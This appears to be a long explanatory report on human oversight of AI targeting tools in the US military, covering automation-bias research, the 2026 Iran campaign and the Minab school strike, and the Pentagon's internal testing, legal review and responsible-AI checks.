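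Experience of a reliable machine may make people worse at catching its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI system. Its first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A targeting officer may see thousands of correct suggestions, rather than ten, before the machine makes a serious mistake.

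### When the advice comes as fluent text

A language model can leave a reviewer with even less independent information, because it selects which facts she sees. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* makes the same point about military AI, arguing that although a person formally authorises the use of force, the system has already framed the decision.

Fluent explanations also make advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible, but not directly tested, that fluent models cause more automation bias than older software. Doctors do over-rely on language models, but it is still unclear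 whether they do so more than with a simple label, and an officer approving strikes works under different pressures from a doctor.

### The freedom to refuse

An officer may have the time and knowledge to doubt a target but still feel unable to reject it. Experiments rarely test this, since participants have no commander waiting for an answer. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that deliberation shrinks when people start to measure success by the speed and scale of targeting. If a headquarters counts the targets its staff process each day, for example, every refusal looks like lost output.

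Written procedures can have the same effect. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that if an organisation tells its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting error is the leaders' fault rather than a bias in the operator. They think this may explain the dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system that searched for suspected fighters in Gaza. Early reports claimed that officers had only seconds to review each target. The three researchers think those reports are probably wrong and attribute the outcome to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If they are right, giving officers more time would have changed little.

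Refusing a recommended strike matters even when the target is lawful, because the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Forces have often shown restraint partly because they could not find or strike every target. Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. He raises the theoretical concern that so many targets could greatly increase destruction without any breach of the law. As one response, he has considered a presumption that an AI-assisted strike is unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, but he acknowledges that this could tempt defenders to place more of their forces among civilians.

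### The case for using the machine

People also misidentify targets without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, he authorised fire on a spot where radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to place the enemy. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines decide whom to kill, but he thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have prevented his mistake.

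Good tools may help most when people are tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, found that automatic cues did not improve performance when operators were alert. But detection with the cues did not get worse as operators tired, which is useful on a long watch. However, tired operators became more confident in their false alarms, so they may be less likely to ask for a second opinion when they most need one.

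Medicine offers clearer evidence of a gain. Mastrianni and Kim (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 medical staff on time-critical decisions about injured patients. The staff made more correct decisions with AI information and recommendations than without AI. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4%, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8% overall and by 9.6% among students. An imperfect aid can therefore do more good than harm if it is right often enough, and how often that is depends on who uses it.

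Speed can also create time for hard cases. In the example of ten reviewers and 1,000 targets, suppose that 800 are simple and take three minutes each. The reviewers would have an hour for each of the other 200. This is the best argument for tools like Maven, but it holds only if someone sorts the cases correctly. If the software wrongly labelled a flat as a command post with high confidence, the case would probably be treated as simple and get only three minutes of review.

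### Which remedies work

Training is the most common proposal. The West Point results suggest that it can help, but they do not separate its effect from that of selecting able students. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to avoid very short courses, which might move people from suspicion to overconfidence. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to have more oversight and control, which it said would require new software and displays as well as new training.

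Warning people that AI can err is a weaker safeguard. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment, had participants sort patterns of light and dark cells. On patterns where the AI gave wrong advice, warned participants erred 32% of the time and unwarned participants 35%, while people working without AI erred only 4% of the time. The warning made more difference in a second phase, when warned participants erred 15% of the time and unwarned participants 24%. It may therefore do more to stop people from learning to make the AI's mistakes than to stop them from following its advice.

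Displays of uncertainty influence people who know how to read them. West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers had randomised the advice, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other. Trained officers may therefore respond sensibly to a reliability rating and still make mistakes if the rating is false.

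According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. An arrow pointing to a launch rail on a truck would meet this condition because an analyst can look for the rail in seconds, but a paragraph saying that a building's "pattern of activity" suggests a command post would not.

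The same research supports making people decide before they see the advice. An analyst could record what she thinks a building is before seeing the software's label. Answering first may also explain some of the encouraging results from the aircraft experiments, in which everyone did so. On Maven's screen, by contrast, the box around a truck can be the first thing an analyst notices. The drawback of deciding first is that the analyst has to study each object without help, which gives up much of the speed.

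A forced delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Against a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew, so a single waiting period for all targets makes little sense. Commanders could require one for buildings, which do not move, and waive it for incoming missiles.

*Second sources* help if they are independent. In the false-alarm example, when one reviewer rejects half of the false alarms, 51% of approved targets are still false alarms. If a second reviewer, who doesn't know the first one's answer, rejects half of those that remain, the share falls to 34%. It falls less if the second reviewer sees the first approval and checks less carefully, or if both rely on the same misleading image. Using two reviewers also doubles the work.

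Some of the most useful fixes are to equipment and procedures. The commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warn the crew if the IFF fails. The Defense Science Board found that the main IFF system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it permanently.

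*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and proposes certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. That would be a good time to demand usable displays and known error rates. But Patriot and Aegis show that much also depends on how a military service uses a system afterwards. Without a new contract, a commander can add reviewers, reduce the number of targets, or insert known false targets to measure how many the staff catch.

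## What does the use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran show?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) called it the most AI-intensive conflict in history. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, is therefore the main test so far of AI-assisted battle management. Experiments on how people respond to a machine's advice cannot reproduce a headquarters that has to choose thousands of targets in a war. The public evidence from the campaign is fairly good on speed but very thin on human judgement.

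### What the military used, and for which steps

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his command used "advanced AI tools" to sift data. According to DefenseScoop, he did not name them, though the military had reportedly used Maven and Anthropic's Claude. The British magazine Prospect, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven generated military targets in the first 24 hours.

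The software's role after that is harder to establish. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that commanders can use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and draw up new lists from damage reports within minutes. Central Command has not confirmed that its staff used all of these functions.

Even less is public about AI inside the weapons. Senator Mark Kelly asked Major General Steven Marks whether AI was assisting targeting decisions in the operation, and asked specifically about LUCAS, a cheap attack drone. Kelly said LUCAS could resist jamming autonomously and that he believed it had some ability to swarm. Marks replied that he could not go into great depth in an open hearing, according to the transcript on Capitol Releases.

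American forces had struck 5,500 targets by 11 March, including about 1,000 on the first day, according to The Washington Post (2026). That is an average of about 460 a day over 12 days, or about 410 a day after the first day. CSET, relying on media reports, describes Maven as a key enabler of this pace. It probably was, but the pace also depended on the supply of missiles and aircraft and on planning done before the war. A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" for the initial strikes. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same staff could have handled without AI.

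Officials have consistently said that humans make the decisions. Cooper told a Pentagon briefing during the ceasefire that "humans are always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Nothing public contradicts them, but both statements are about who gave the final approval, not what that person knew about the target.

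### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once belonged to the base. According to Just Security, the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when it was fenced off, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt.

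Counts of the dead differ, but in all of them most of the dead were children. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, counted at least 157 killed and 95 wounded in its October update. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Reporters could not easily check these numbers because Iran controls foreign journalists' access to such places, as AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) explained.

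According to ProPublica, President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had hit the school. Four days later The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The newspaper said officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) also cites an official who said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault.

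Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation, according to WFMD. The general submitted a first version in April, and Central Command kept it. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week. Commanders had not ordered the third stage, in which the DIA normally reviews all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took so long because the failures went back years.

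The explanation matters for later strikes as well as for assigning blame. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with the people involved, so commanders who were still launching strikes could not learn from them.

### Old data, human decisions and Maven

The best-supported cause is old data. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital tool not connected to the official target database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but nobody updated the database. GAO had found the same kind of failure across the joint network.

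Human decisions also seem to have contributed. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Its sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If the account is right, people overrode valid warnings from the software, which is the reverse of automation bias.

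In September Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from Pentagon officials familiar with the internal inquiry. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), a Russian-language summary of it in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. If so, they showed automation bias by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. This account and the one in which commanders bypassed alerts could both be true, because those commanders and the staff who trusted Maven need not have been the same people. It is unclear whether the alerts about old data also appeared on Maven's screens.

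Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The first claim is a fair description of a supplier's role. But if Maven's users thought the software checked the age of the data, and Palantir thought that was the users' job, then nobody was checking the data's age.

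Staff cuts removed another check. Kalinin reports that the Pentagon had cut its civilian harm teams by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The team's job was to look for civilians near targets, but no one from it reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A reviewer relying on the same database might still have missed the school.

Some accounts go further than this evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, retells Bloomberg's findings, but they do not support its headline. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. In March, the Times had reported that investigators were examining AI but that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran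 school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attributed the same view to former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

| Claim about Minab | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The strike killed more than 150 people at a working school, most of them children | Established | Several counts, though few outsiders could visit |
| The missiles were American | Very well supported | Officials' accounts of the preliminary inquiry; no formal admission as of July |
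| Old intelligence led to the strike | Very well supported | Consistent accounts from officials; the full report is unpublished |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Reported | Unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| Staff relied on Maven to catch old data | Reported | Officials who spoke to Bloomberg; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| An AI model proposed, ranked or mislabelled the school | Unknown | No public evidence either way |

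The chief executive of Anthropic, which built Claude, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

The legal question depends less on AI. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Iran*, argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The CNN report strengthens that argument, because a commander who has seen a warning that the data are old has less excuse than one with no reason to doubt them.

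### The hearing of 16 September

The hearing in Washington on 16 September appears to have been the one on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body with no power over legislation. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston.

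Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a summary of the report by Oliverio, explains the witnesses' doubts about human approval. AI shortens the path to a strike so much that it becomes hard to tell whether the operator distinguished a military target from a civilian one. The person deciding needs enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

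Those conditions closely match the ones suggested by experiments and the Patriot accidents, but the hearing added little evidence about Epic Fury. Two of the five witnesses came from campaign groups that had already criticised the Minab strike. That does not make them wrong, but there was no witness from the Pentagon who could explain how officers had approved targets. The department's general answer to such criticism is still Cooper and Hegseth's assurance that people make the decisions.

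In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked in a letter quoted by Common Dreams whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask the department about AI targeting and protections for civilians.

### Records that would settle the matter

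The fact that somebody approved each strike is not enough for an outsider to judge how much control humans had. The table lists the records that would help, and what was public by early December 2026.

| Record | What it would reveal | Public so far |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of recommendations and approvals | Whether software or a person first proposed a target, and who accepted it | Nothing |
| The evidence on screen at approval | The age of the images and any warnings | Fragments about Minab, from unnamed officials |
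| Time per target | How long people examined each one, before the war and on the day | Only totals of targets struck |
| Rate of rejection | How often reviewers refused a proposal, and why | Nothing |
| Error rates in the war | How often the software mislabelled objects or missed them | Nothing |
| Reviews after strikes | Whether the target was what the staff believed | Leaked findings on Minab; no published report |

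None of these records is enough alone. If reviewers rejected two proposals in 1,000, they might have approved almost everything without looking, or earlier reviewers might already have removed the bad targets. The logs could help separate these explanations by showing how many proposals each stage removed and how long it took.

If people bypassed alerts about old data, the platform may have recorded who did so and when. That record would be better evidence than any interview because it would show that a person received the warning and chose to proceed.

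The department can reasonably keep some of this information secret. Full logs could expose intelligence sources, and even a rejection rate might help an enemy estimate how often a decoy would succeed. But investigators with security clearances could read the logs, and the department could publish totals for a whole campaign after a delay. Two dozen Democratic senators, quoted by Cohen, saw no justification for withholding an unclassified account of the Minab strike.

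A proposed amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) would require a report on the accuracy and reliability of the AI tools, including false positives and false negatives. It would also require a finding on whether any AI system had selected targets or authorised attacks without "direct, real-time intervention, oversight, or confirmation" by a member of the armed forces. The error figures would be valuable, more so than the finding on confirmation, which would not show how carefully anyone had checked before confirming.

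### More precise strikes, or more than people could check?

Supporters of military AI expect it to make strikes more accurate as well as faster, because it can compare more sources than a staff could read. Cooper, for example, has claimed that the tools lead to "smarter decisions". After the Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare sites in Iran, he denied American involvement in every case except Minab, saying that the other 38 had no "US munition nexus at all", according to Airwars. If he is right, American forces made one known error of this kind in a campaign of more than 5,500 targets.

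That would be a low rate, but it rests on the command's own assessment and covers only schools and healthcare sites. The Intercept (2026) cites a count by the Human Rights Activists News Agency of 1,700 civilians killed in Iran, but Israel was also bombing the country, and some of those deaths may have occurred in lawful attacks on military targets. Neither number is enough to determine whether AI made strikes more or less accurate without a comparable figure from a campaign fought without AI.

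The word "precise" can also mislead, because a missile is precise if it lands where its operators aimed it, whatever is there. At Minab the missiles apparently hit the coordinates they were given, but a school was at those coordinates.

Critics argue, for example in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), that AI increases the number and pace of strikes until human oversight becomes a formality. The reports on Minab give this some support. According to Erfan's account of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven helped cut the work of building and checking target lists from hours to minutes. CNN's sources said that commanders ignored warnings because they were in a hurry.

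But such a mistake can happen without AI. The Decoder notes that American target data in Syria were sometimes 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, before Maven existed as a targeting platform. The analyst's note on Minab went astray in 2019, and if the school was on a list prepared in advance, planners had time to check it before the first day. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare a recent satellite image with the database entry, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 31 analysts. A large headquarters could do that before a war, but repeating it each day for hundreds of new targets would be much harder.

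Faster tools let a headquarters prepare more strikes, and commanders appear to have used that capacity without a matching increase in checks. The evidence therefore supports this narrower criticism, but not the claim that AI chose the school. Software could also help prevent such errors by comparing thousands of old records with new images. According to Erfan, Palantir added functions to Maven after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers have missed. These functions could catch another error like the one in Minab, provided that commanders do not bypass those warnings too.

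## Who checks inside the Pentagon that the policies are followed?

In most of the Pentagon's internal checks, the people who examine a system or a strike work for the organisation that wanted it. For example, officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the Minab strike, and in July Central Command still held the first version of the report on what went wrong. Since 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has sharply cut the staff of the operational test office, one of the most independent of these checks.

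### One drone from idea to use

Suppose the Army wants an armed drone that searches a region for missile launchers and attacks any it finds. The drone selects its own targets, so it is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 and is subject to every check in the table. Several of these checks overlap in time.

| Check | Who does it | Tie to the organisation being checked | If the result is bad | What the public sees |
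|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI assessment | Army staff, with guidance from the CDAO | Same service | No set consequence | Nothing routine |
| Legal weapons review | Army lawyers | Same service, but outside the drone programme | The Army must change the drone, restrict it or give it up | Usually nothing |
| Tests | The programme's engineers, then the Army's operational testers | Same service | Repairs, more tests or acceptance of the fault | Little |
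| Oversight of tests | Director of operational test and evaluation | Independent of the Army, under the defense secretary | A critical report, though the Army may still buy the drone | Annual reports, which the office took off its website by August 2026 |
| Senior review | Three top Pentagon officials | Outside the Army, under the defense secretary | No development or fielding without a waiver | Nothing |
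| Authorisation to attack | The commander with engagement authority | Responsible for the mission's success | The drone stays on the ground | Nothing |
| Investigation of a wrong strike | Usually an officer appointed by the command | Often the same command | Discipline, new procedures or no action | Whatever the command releases |

The lawyers check whether a weapon could be lawfully used at all. *Winning by the Rules*, an article by Wood and Hamilton (2026), explains that the United States has done these reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, and that Directive 5000.01 now requires them. A drone that nobody could direct at a military target would fail. Passing means only that a drone has some lawful uses, so the commander still has to decide whether attacking a launcher beside a school is one of them.

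The legal review, the tests and the senior review draw on much the same evidence, which goes out of date when developers retrain an AI model. Units benefit from retraining on fresh battlefield data, but Wood and Hamilton point out that testing one version can take longer than building the next. A small change to the data can also alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. If reviewers find a fault only at the end, developers have to correct every later version built on the faulty one.

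They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. This would probably catch faults sooner. But the advisers would take part at the companies' discretion and would add no oversight, so the Army would still need someone able to reject the drone.

The commander is the last person who can stop an attack, and depends on what testers have found and reported. After a wrong strike, the department's inspector general can also investigate, with more independence than an officer from the command. But the defense secretary can halt such an inquiry on national security grounds, and President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025.

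Software such as Maven normally needs neither the legal weapons review nor the senior review, so oversight of it relies more on ordinary software testing and on the responsible AI assessment, which a system can fail without any set consequence.

### What GAO found about responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is the department's term for putting its ethical principles into practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress of 14 October 2026, examines how well the department does this. The deputy defense secretary set out six tenets in a May 2021 memorandum. They cover governance, users' trust, the product's life cycle, requirements, cooperation with outsiders and the workforce. The 2022 strategy turned them into 64 lines of effort. The CDAO provides guidance, while the services and agencies do most of the work.

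Officials told GAO that the task of the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was to accelerate the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous assessment and testing, while also streamlining policy barriers. Good testing can speed adoption, because officers are more willing to use software they have reason to trust. But rigorous testing and faster adoption conflict when a test shows that a system should be delayed.

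GAO surveyed ten organisations about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the combatant commands for special operations and cyberspace, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and every military service except the Coast Guard. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which also reports most of the answers below.

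| Answer | Projects out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step on governance | 10 |
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Would monitor the system's output continuously after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Had no requirements that matched the responsible AI tenets | 4 |

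NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says most projects had taken "at least initial steps" on the six tenets. That is a low standard, since a team can take a first step without changing its product. These results don't include a single figure for how many projects followed the guidance.

The four projects with no matching requirements are the clearest gap, because contractors have little reason to supply software that users can audit if nobody requires it. The three uncertain answers on monitoring are also a concern, because a classifier that worked in the desert may fail in snow, and monitoring is needed to catch the failure. But some projects were at an early stage, and their managers may not yet have planned for deployment. The six teams that had found risks may have assessed their projects more carefully than the others.

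Officials gave several reasons for the gaps. The Marine Corps said that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms, according to Bot Mutiny. Officials also told GAO that they needed more access to people who knew the guidance.

The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A 2023 memorandum had authorised the ten, including an AI ethicist. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it to report to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also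 one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies are supposed to share solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four organisations said that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, struggled to learn from others while building its own governance system. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. In April 2026, almost four years after the strategy, CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete.

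GAO made two recommendations to the defense secretary:

- have the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule;
- have the CDAO address the division's staffing needs.

It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The department accepted both new recommendations by email but had implemented neither by 22 October. It did not answer NPR's question about when it would.

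The survey covered ten projects, a small part of the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February 2026, and officials thought the real total was higher. GAO did not design the sample to represent the whole department. The answers came from officials describing their own work, so any bias probably favors the projects.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets come from "a memo" and are "not a department instruction". The department has signalled that staff should follow them, but a project that ignores them breaks no binding rule. Hegseth has objected to the kind of process that GAO wants to strengthen. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. His complaint about delay is fair, but going about nine months without a council meeting did not speed up the members' work.

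### Senior reviews and waivers since 2012

The senior review is binding, unlike the responsible AI tenets, but the public knows much less about how it works in practice. The only firm figure is from March 2019, when the policy was more than six years old and a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. According to Human Rights Watch, a Congressional Research Service paper from the same year also identified no weapon that had gone through it.

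The count may be zero because the services had no autonomous weapon ready for development that needed review by the three senior officials. The best-known American weapons that can select targets by themselves are defences such as Aegis and Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles, and the directive exempts supervised defences of this kind. Alternatively, the services may have classed borderline weapons as semi-autonomous, which would have avoided the review. Human Rights Watch called for clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs the senior officials' review.

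Officials became less forthcoming after Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks reissued the directive in 2023. At a briefing for campaign groups that January, an unnamed official said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons the directive covered, but would not discuss individual systems. In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop that the department had started the new review process and was applying it rigorously, but that the details were classified. The department's spokesperson gave no reason for refusing to discuss particular weapons.

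The refusal was more significant because Hicks had just launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. She said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, which does not rule out that some were. The public could not tell whether any Replicator drone had gone to the senior officials for review.

There is no public count of waivers either, and the reports on them that the department must now send to Congress can be classified.

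### Fewer testers, civilian harm staff and military lawyers

Hegseth ordered the cuts to the operational test office (DOT&E), which oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions, on 27 May 2025. He put its senior civilian leaders on leave and ended all contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary. Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, became acting head.

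The order cut the staff by more than half, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Hegseth wrote that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons to the forces. The department also says the cuts save money. Former senior defence officials accepted that a smaller office might get weapons to the forces faster, but warned that the Pentagon would lose critical independent oversight.

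A year later GAO examined the results. The office had lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The remaining staff had to take on extra programmes, some outside their main expertise. The oversight list contained 173 programmes in 2025, according to Legis1. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* also reported that a stoppage on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that supplied much of the office's analysis, told CBS News in 2025 that it would reduce its own workforce.

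GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. Undocumented faults are particularly dangerous because commanders can't plan around them. A commander who knows that a drone confuses tankers with launchers, for example, can keep it away from fuel depots.

Oversight is weakest for the fastest programmes. Many use the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that skips some of the usual steps. The test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its work on these programmes. By February 2026 its oversight list still included only 15 of roughly 110, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staff at the office told GAO of a concern, not a finding, that the services might use this route to avoid some operational testing. A service that wants an AI-guided drone quickly would have good reason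 to choose the same route.

The rules for testing were already weak before the staff cuts. A separate GAO review found that department-wide policies for the middle tier and for major programmes largely failed to reflect good commercial practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. Adding testers would not fully make up for involving them late.

By August 2026 the office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Outsiders could learn from the reports which weapons worked badly, and without them it is harder to judge whether the smaller office still finds faults.

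Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme against the advice of senior officers, according to Rose and Allam (2026) in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. The advice suggests that senior officers valued the work, as outside critics did. Hegseth's complaint about "stupid rules of engagement" suggests that he saw such work as a burden on troops, though it does not explain why he cut the staff. After the internal objections, the Pentagon began to consider restoring part of the programme, Bowman and Fadel (2026) reported at the end of August in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*.

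The administration has used roughly 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and special assistant US attorneys, according to Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*. In June 2026 a House panel dropped a proposed limit on such assignments, as Novelly (2026) reported in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*. A bipartisan proposal later that month, described in Novelly's *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* (2026), would direct GAO to study the effect on readiness and morale. The total of 600 is not enough to tell whether fewer lawyers now review weapons or advise on strikes, because that depends on which lawyers left and who replaced them.

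The changes among senior military lawyers bear more directly on independence. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to act as roadblocks to a president's orders. In July 2026 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced that he was retiring nearly a year early. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) reports that he cited personal reasons, so his departure is weak evidence of pressure. The dismissals are stronger evidence, because a lawyer who has seen a superior dismissed as an obstacle has a reason to object less often.

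### Can the department enforce rules on itself?

The department writes its own policy on autonomous weapons and now has to revise it every year. Its officials interpret the policy, the deputy secretary can waive the main review, and the department decides what to keep secret. Critics can reasonably argue that a senior official who finds a rule inconvenient can therefore often change or waive it instead of breaking it. They can also argue that if someone further down breaks a rule, the public will probably learn of it only through a leak or from a superior who wants it known.

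The 2023 revision changed the definition of an "unintended engagement", and the effect is disputed. The 2012 directive defined it as a use of force resulting in *damage* to people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The new definition covers the use of force *against* such people or objects. If a drone hits the right launcher and the blast destroys a clinic next door, the old wording seems to cover the damage to the clinic, while the new wording arguably does not. Human Rights Watch read the change as a narrowing, but a Pentagon official told campaigners that the purpose was to broaden the definition. No court has ruled on the question, so testers will apply whichever reading their superiors prefer.

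Orders in an armed force are binding in a way that a company's code of ethics is not. A colonel who sent an autonomous drone into battle without the required approvals could lose command within a day and later face a court-martial. Enforcement works best for definite rules, such as the requirement to obtain two approvals. Military law makes it a crime to violate a lawful general order, but a provision that offers only general guidance may not support a charge. The directive does not define the appropriate level of judgement, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an officer had failed to exercise it. The code of military justice also does not apply to the defense secretary or the civilian under secretaries, so a court-martial cannot try them, although the president can dismiss them.

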